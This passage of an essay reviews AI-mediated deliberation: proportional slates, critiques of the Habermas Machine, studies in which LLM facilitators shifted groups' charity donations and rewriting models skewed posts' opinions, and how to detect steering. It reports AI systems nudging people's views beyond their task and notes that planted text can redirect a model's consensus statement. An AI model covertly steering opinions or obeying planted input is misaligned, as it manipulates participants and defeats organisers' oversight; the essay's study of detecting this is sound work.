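| Statements on the slate | People per statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | M |
| 2 | 5 | A and M |
| 5 | 2 | Three versions of A and two of B |

When the process produces one statement, it maximises the lowest rating, as Blair and Larson's search is meant to do with likelihoods. If it produces five, everyone gets their favourite and there is no compromise.

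Balanced justified representation offers little protection when there is only one statement. Only a group of all ten people could object, so the condition allows A even though four of them rate it 0. The proportional veto core excludes A because those four can block it. With two statements, balanced justified representation rules out a slate of two versions of M, even though everyone rates M at 4, because the other six people all prefer A and are a large enough group to object.

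Fish and colleagues intended this preference for specific statements. In one of their examples, two people can be given one of two slates. The first has a separate statement for each person, worth 3 to that person and 0 to the other. The second has two shared statements, each worth 2 to both people. Only the first slate meets their condition. This preference suits a report on public opinion, where vague shared statements would hide what people think, but a mediator would want the shared statements instead.

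The abortion study shows how far a slate can fall short of common ground. People rated their assigned statement 5.31 on average, but their average rating across all ten statements was 2.74, between "moderately" and "well". Three of the five statements on the greedy process's slate were clearly in favour of abortion rights and one was clearly against. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. An organiser could learn from this slate which positions exist and roughly how common they are, but couldn't publish it as something all 100 people agree on.

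A slate is also easier to check than a single statement of common ground, because each person only has to recognise their view in one of its statements. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants vote on both the slate and statements they wrote themselves. The organisers would adopt the slate only if none of the participants' statements gave a large enough group a justified complaint.

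## Whether agreement is the right aim, and who can steer it

All the measures so far rest on the assumption that a group is better off with a text its members can accept. Political theorists have questioned this, mostly in response to the Habermas Machine, and their objections would apply even if every score were accurate. For example, a commentary in Communications of the ACM accepts the study's statistics but describes its view of deliberation as arguably too simple.

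### Does deliberation have to end in agreement?

Tessler and colleagues named their system after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed, in their words, that "agreement will emerge" when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that this misreads Habermas. For Habermas, people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to impose their position. But they may still disagree, and that doesn't mean the discussion has failed. In a 2022 article Habermas calls consensus "unattainable". He instead emphasizes that people should exchange reasons in public and be able to challenge any result later, along with the rules that produced it.

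According to Palomo Hernández, the Habermas Machine replaces this openness with a requirement to produce agreement, because a run that produced none would count as a failure. Participants write and rank alone, so they cannot change each other's minds by arguing. The system also takes people's preferences as given and looks for a text that satisfies them, whereas deliberation should let people ask what they ought to want.

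In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe is more sympathetic. He or she thinks AI can benefit deliberation, but that a machine for generating consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement, its moral inclusivity and the kind of rationality it implies. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) takes Volpe's main point to be that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in communicating, which they lose if they can't contest how a system represents them.

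Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this, arguing that a group statement need not express a single view and that people may endorse it as a fair record of "settled disagreement". *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* adds that a statement could take the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" and set the agenda for a later discussion. It also describes the system's outputs as proposals that participants can criticise or reject.

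This answers the objection that the system ends debate, since nothing in the published design stops a group from reopening a question. It is less convincing on whether the system has to produce agreement. In the experiments, the last vote was between two drafts, so a group couldn't reject both.

The reply also makes endorsement harder to interpret. If a record of disagreement counts as common ground, people may rate it highly only because they find it accurate. Organisers would have to ask them separately whether they share a position.

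Some of the other measures share the built-in assumption that Palomo Hernández criticises. The Schulze method always picks a winner, and there is always some statement with a critical ε of 0 or nearly 0. By these measures, even people who want incompatible things have common ground. Endorsement rates and bridging scores can at least show when every candidate is unacceptable. A simple remedy would be to add "we have no joint position on this" to the list of candidates, so that people could rank unacceptable statements below it.

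*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* defends the lack of argument between participants as a form of caucus mediation, in which a mediator meets each party privately. People may speak more honestly when the other participants aren't watching. In surveys after the experiments, participants mostly felt that they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt pressured to adopt a view. But the essay concedes that private mediation does little to build trust and empathy, which a group may need to carry out what it agreed. Private drafting seems easier to defend as one stage of a process in which people also talk to each other.

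### Values in the design

Palomo Hernández also argues that the designers' choices reflect a view of democracy, which the designers present as neutral. Three of these choices matter most here.

- **The targets.** Tessler and colleagues praise their system as time-efficient, fair and scalable. Palomo Hernández objects that speed can come at the expense of depth, and that adding more individuals doesn't connect a small group to the wider public. The organisations that normally make this connection have no place in the process.
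- **The data.** The designers and their language model chose the questions. The designers' own examples included whether horoscopes are good for people and whether to "further increase" corporation tax, which may suggest that the tax has already gone up a lot. In a democracy, Palomo Hernández argues, the members should control the agenda.
- **The aggregation rule.** Palomo Hernández calls the system's idea of fairness utilitarian, because it seeks the highest total satisfaction.

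The objection to the questions applies more to the experiments than to the Habermas Machine itself, because a group could use the system on its own questions. Palomo Hernández partly concedes this. The charge of utilitarianism fits the 2022 system of Bakker and colleagues, which maximised average predicted agreement. It fits the Habermas Machine less well, because the Schulze method uses only rankings.

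The general point is still correct. In the example of the five voters, Schulze selects the present speed limits and a veto rule selects the compromise, and no fact about the voters determines which rule is right. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* treats this as an advantage, because organisers can see the rule and change it, for instance to give minorities more influence. But it matters who can change it. Zaghouani suggests that facilitators and participants' representatives agree beforehand how much weight the system may give to endorsement, coverage and minority views. That would answer much of the objection, though nobody has yet shown that people would find this negotiation worth their time.

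Palomo Hernández judged only the published design because the public could not use the tool. It is therefore still unclear how much these choices matter in practice compared with what participants write.

### When unrelated statements count as consensus

Polis's use of the word "consensus" has also drawn criticism. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) describes a civic association near Amsterdam, led by Rogier de la Rive Box, that tried Polis once and gave it up because the statements Polis identified as consensus had "no substantive connections" with each other. This is one organiser's complaint, and Connor found no other public criticism like it.

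The complaint follows from how Polis works, since it uses only people's votes and not the meaning of the statements. Drivers and cyclists might both approve of better street lighting and of publishing accident figures, but these two agreements don't amount to a position on speed limits. Somebody still has to decide whether the points of agreement Polis finds form a position.

A language model could combine participants' statements into one text, and the developers of Polis have experimented with this. Connor expects the result to be an "illusion of consensus", a generic statement that many people accept, for two reasons. The first is that people form opinions in relation to others, so votes on isolated statements don't capture public opinion. This is the stronger reason, because Polis users can't reply to one another and never have to defend a vote. The second is that a language model has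 no access to the world its text describes, but the participants do, and they can reject a text that gets it wrong. Connor's evidence comes mainly from the developers' talks and papers, so it shows more about how they think about consensus than about what participants made of the results.

Revel and Pénigaud reply more generally that a people's collective will doesn't exist independently of the procedures used to find it. Elections, polls and AI-written statements all represent it in ways that may be reasonable but are never final. They therefore propose using AI-written statements as compasses that suggest a direction, and warn against making them binding or using them to justify decisions after the fact. Calling a statement consensus would then matter less, but it would still matter, because a non-binding statement can influence a government and somebody may have influenced what the statement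 says.

### Language models in live discussions

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested how a language model affects a group when it joins the conversation. In two studies, 879 people in groups of three helped divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. Each group played three rounds, with three charities in each. In each round, members privately divided a budget, discussed it by text for five minutes, and privately divided it again. They knew that closer agreement would give their group more influence over the donations.

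The first study, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, giving each the same short prompt. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini. Each group had one round with a facilitator that mainly summarised, one with a facilitator that watched for problems such as premature agreement, and one with no facilitator.

Facilitation did not significantly increase consensus. The second study was large enough to have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, so a large one is unlikely in this setting. But every group, facilitated or not, had an incentive to agree, and five minutes is a short time. The models were also small, fast ones from 2025.

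The facilitators changed what the groups chose, shifting some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points, although their job was to help people agree and not to promote a charity. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and with nine charities and several conditions, the largest shift probably overstates the typical one.

An agreement score can't detect such a shift. Suppose three people would each split the budget 40, 30 and 30 per cent between three charities without a facilitator, and 45, 25 and 30 per cent with one. They agree perfectly in both cases, but with the facilitator, 5 per cent of the budget moves from the second charity to the first.

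The participants didn't seem to object. They preferred facilitated discussions, mainly because they found them more inclusive, yet neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation. They also reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitators shifted the results. The Habermas Machine's participants felt that they had influenced the outcome and that nobody had pressed them. They may have been right, but their feelings are weak evidence of that. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a similar worry from the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who suggest that people may trust the Habermas Machine because they misunderstand design choices such as how it ranks statements.

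### How a small bias can grow

A model can influence a conversation by rewriting what people post. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to rewrite social media posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning. Every model shifted the opinions expressed in a consistent direction on at least some topics. One of Google's Gemma models made posts more favourable to every topic except atheism. The topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of this bias may be a habit of positive writing rather than a political lean.

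The researchers then modelled what happens when people keep reading each other's edited messages. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and person $i$ updates theirs as follows:

$$x_i(t+1)=\lambda_i\,x_i(0)+(1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\,f(x_j(t))$$

Here $x_i(0)$ is the person's original opinion and $\lambda_i$ is how stubbornly they keep to it. $W_{ij}$ is the influence of person $j$ on person $i$, and each person's influences add up to 1. The function $f$ is what the AI does to an opinion on its way to the reader. In the simplest version,

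$$f(x)=m\,x+(1-m)\,\nu$$

so the AI pulls every opinion towards a fixed point $\nu$, and a smaller $m$ means a stronger pull. The AI acts like an extra neighbour who talks to everyone and never changes its opinion.

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 and the AI moves each message a tenth of the way towards 0.8 ($m=0.9$, $\nu=0.8$). A single edit changes 0.5 to 0.53. If people give their original opinion a weight of only 0.2, everyone settles at about 0.59, a shift nearly three times as large. If they give it a weight of 0.5, they settle at about 0.53 and the bias doesn't grow. Whether the bias grows therefore depends on how easily people are influenced as well as on the AI. Simulations on real social networks also showed biases growing. But people may be more stubborn about abortion than about a new subject, and they may learn to discount edited messages.

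Something similar could happen when a system merges statements in stages, as *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* proposes for 1,000 residents. If a model with the same bias wrote the text at each of three stages, a position of 0.5 would end up at about 0.58. Residents could object at each stage, but each shift would be small and easy to miss.

### Organisers and participants

The people who run a system can also steer it, sometimes with a single sentence. On X, users can ask the language model Grok to explain a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues gave Grok a set of posts about abortion, using the instructions X had published. Grok's explanations supported the post's position more often for posts against abortion than for posts in favour of abortion rights. The researchers traced the difference to one guideline in X's instructions. The organiser of a deliberation can similarly change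 the prompt, and through it the distribution D that determines who can veto what.

Participants can try to steer as well. The Habermas Machine relies on people writing what they really think, and *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that insincere opinions could skew the statement. The system's complexity offers some protection because it makes the effect of misrepresenting an opinion hard to predict, but people who use it repeatedly may learn what works. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* reports that text planted among the submitted opinions can redirect a model's consensus statement, and that reasoning models resist this better.

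### Which measures would detect steering?

Each measure can detect some kinds of steering and not others:

| Measure | Can detect steering when | Misses it when |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | People dislike the result | They would accept several results, or their opinions have shifted too |
| Minority weight or coverage | The text leans away from the submitted opinions or omits some | A biased model helped people write their opinions, or some opinions are fake |
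| Bridging score | One side objects | Both sides accept the result, or an organiser has chosen convenient groups |
| Critical ε | A large enough coalition prefers most of D to the statement | The statement is in the core, or a biased model supplied D or the rankings |

These measures work best against crude steering, which produces a statement that many people reject. They are much weaker when a group would accept many different statements, because whoever chooses among them has more freedom. In Chooi and colleagues' simulation, most of the statements were in the core. An organiser could have picked whichever core statement best suited a sponsor, and that statement's critical ε would still have been 0.

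Detecting this kind of steering requires comparing outcomes with and without the suspected influence. Parisi and colleagues found the shift in donations because the same groups also had rounds with a different facilitator or none. For written statements, an organiser could give the same opinions to models from several companies and check, over many groups, whether one model's statements consistently lean in one direction. But Tsirtsis and colleagues found that different model families tend to have similar biases, so the comparison should also include statements written by people.

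Zaghouani proposes a test for how much a single contribution influences the statement. The system would remove the contribution, rewrite the relevant part of the statement, and see what changes. A planted text that had redirected the statement should stand out, because removing it would change far more than removing an ordinary opinion. The test is only a proposal, and it would be less useful against a coordinated group, since removing one of 20 similar contributions might change nothing.
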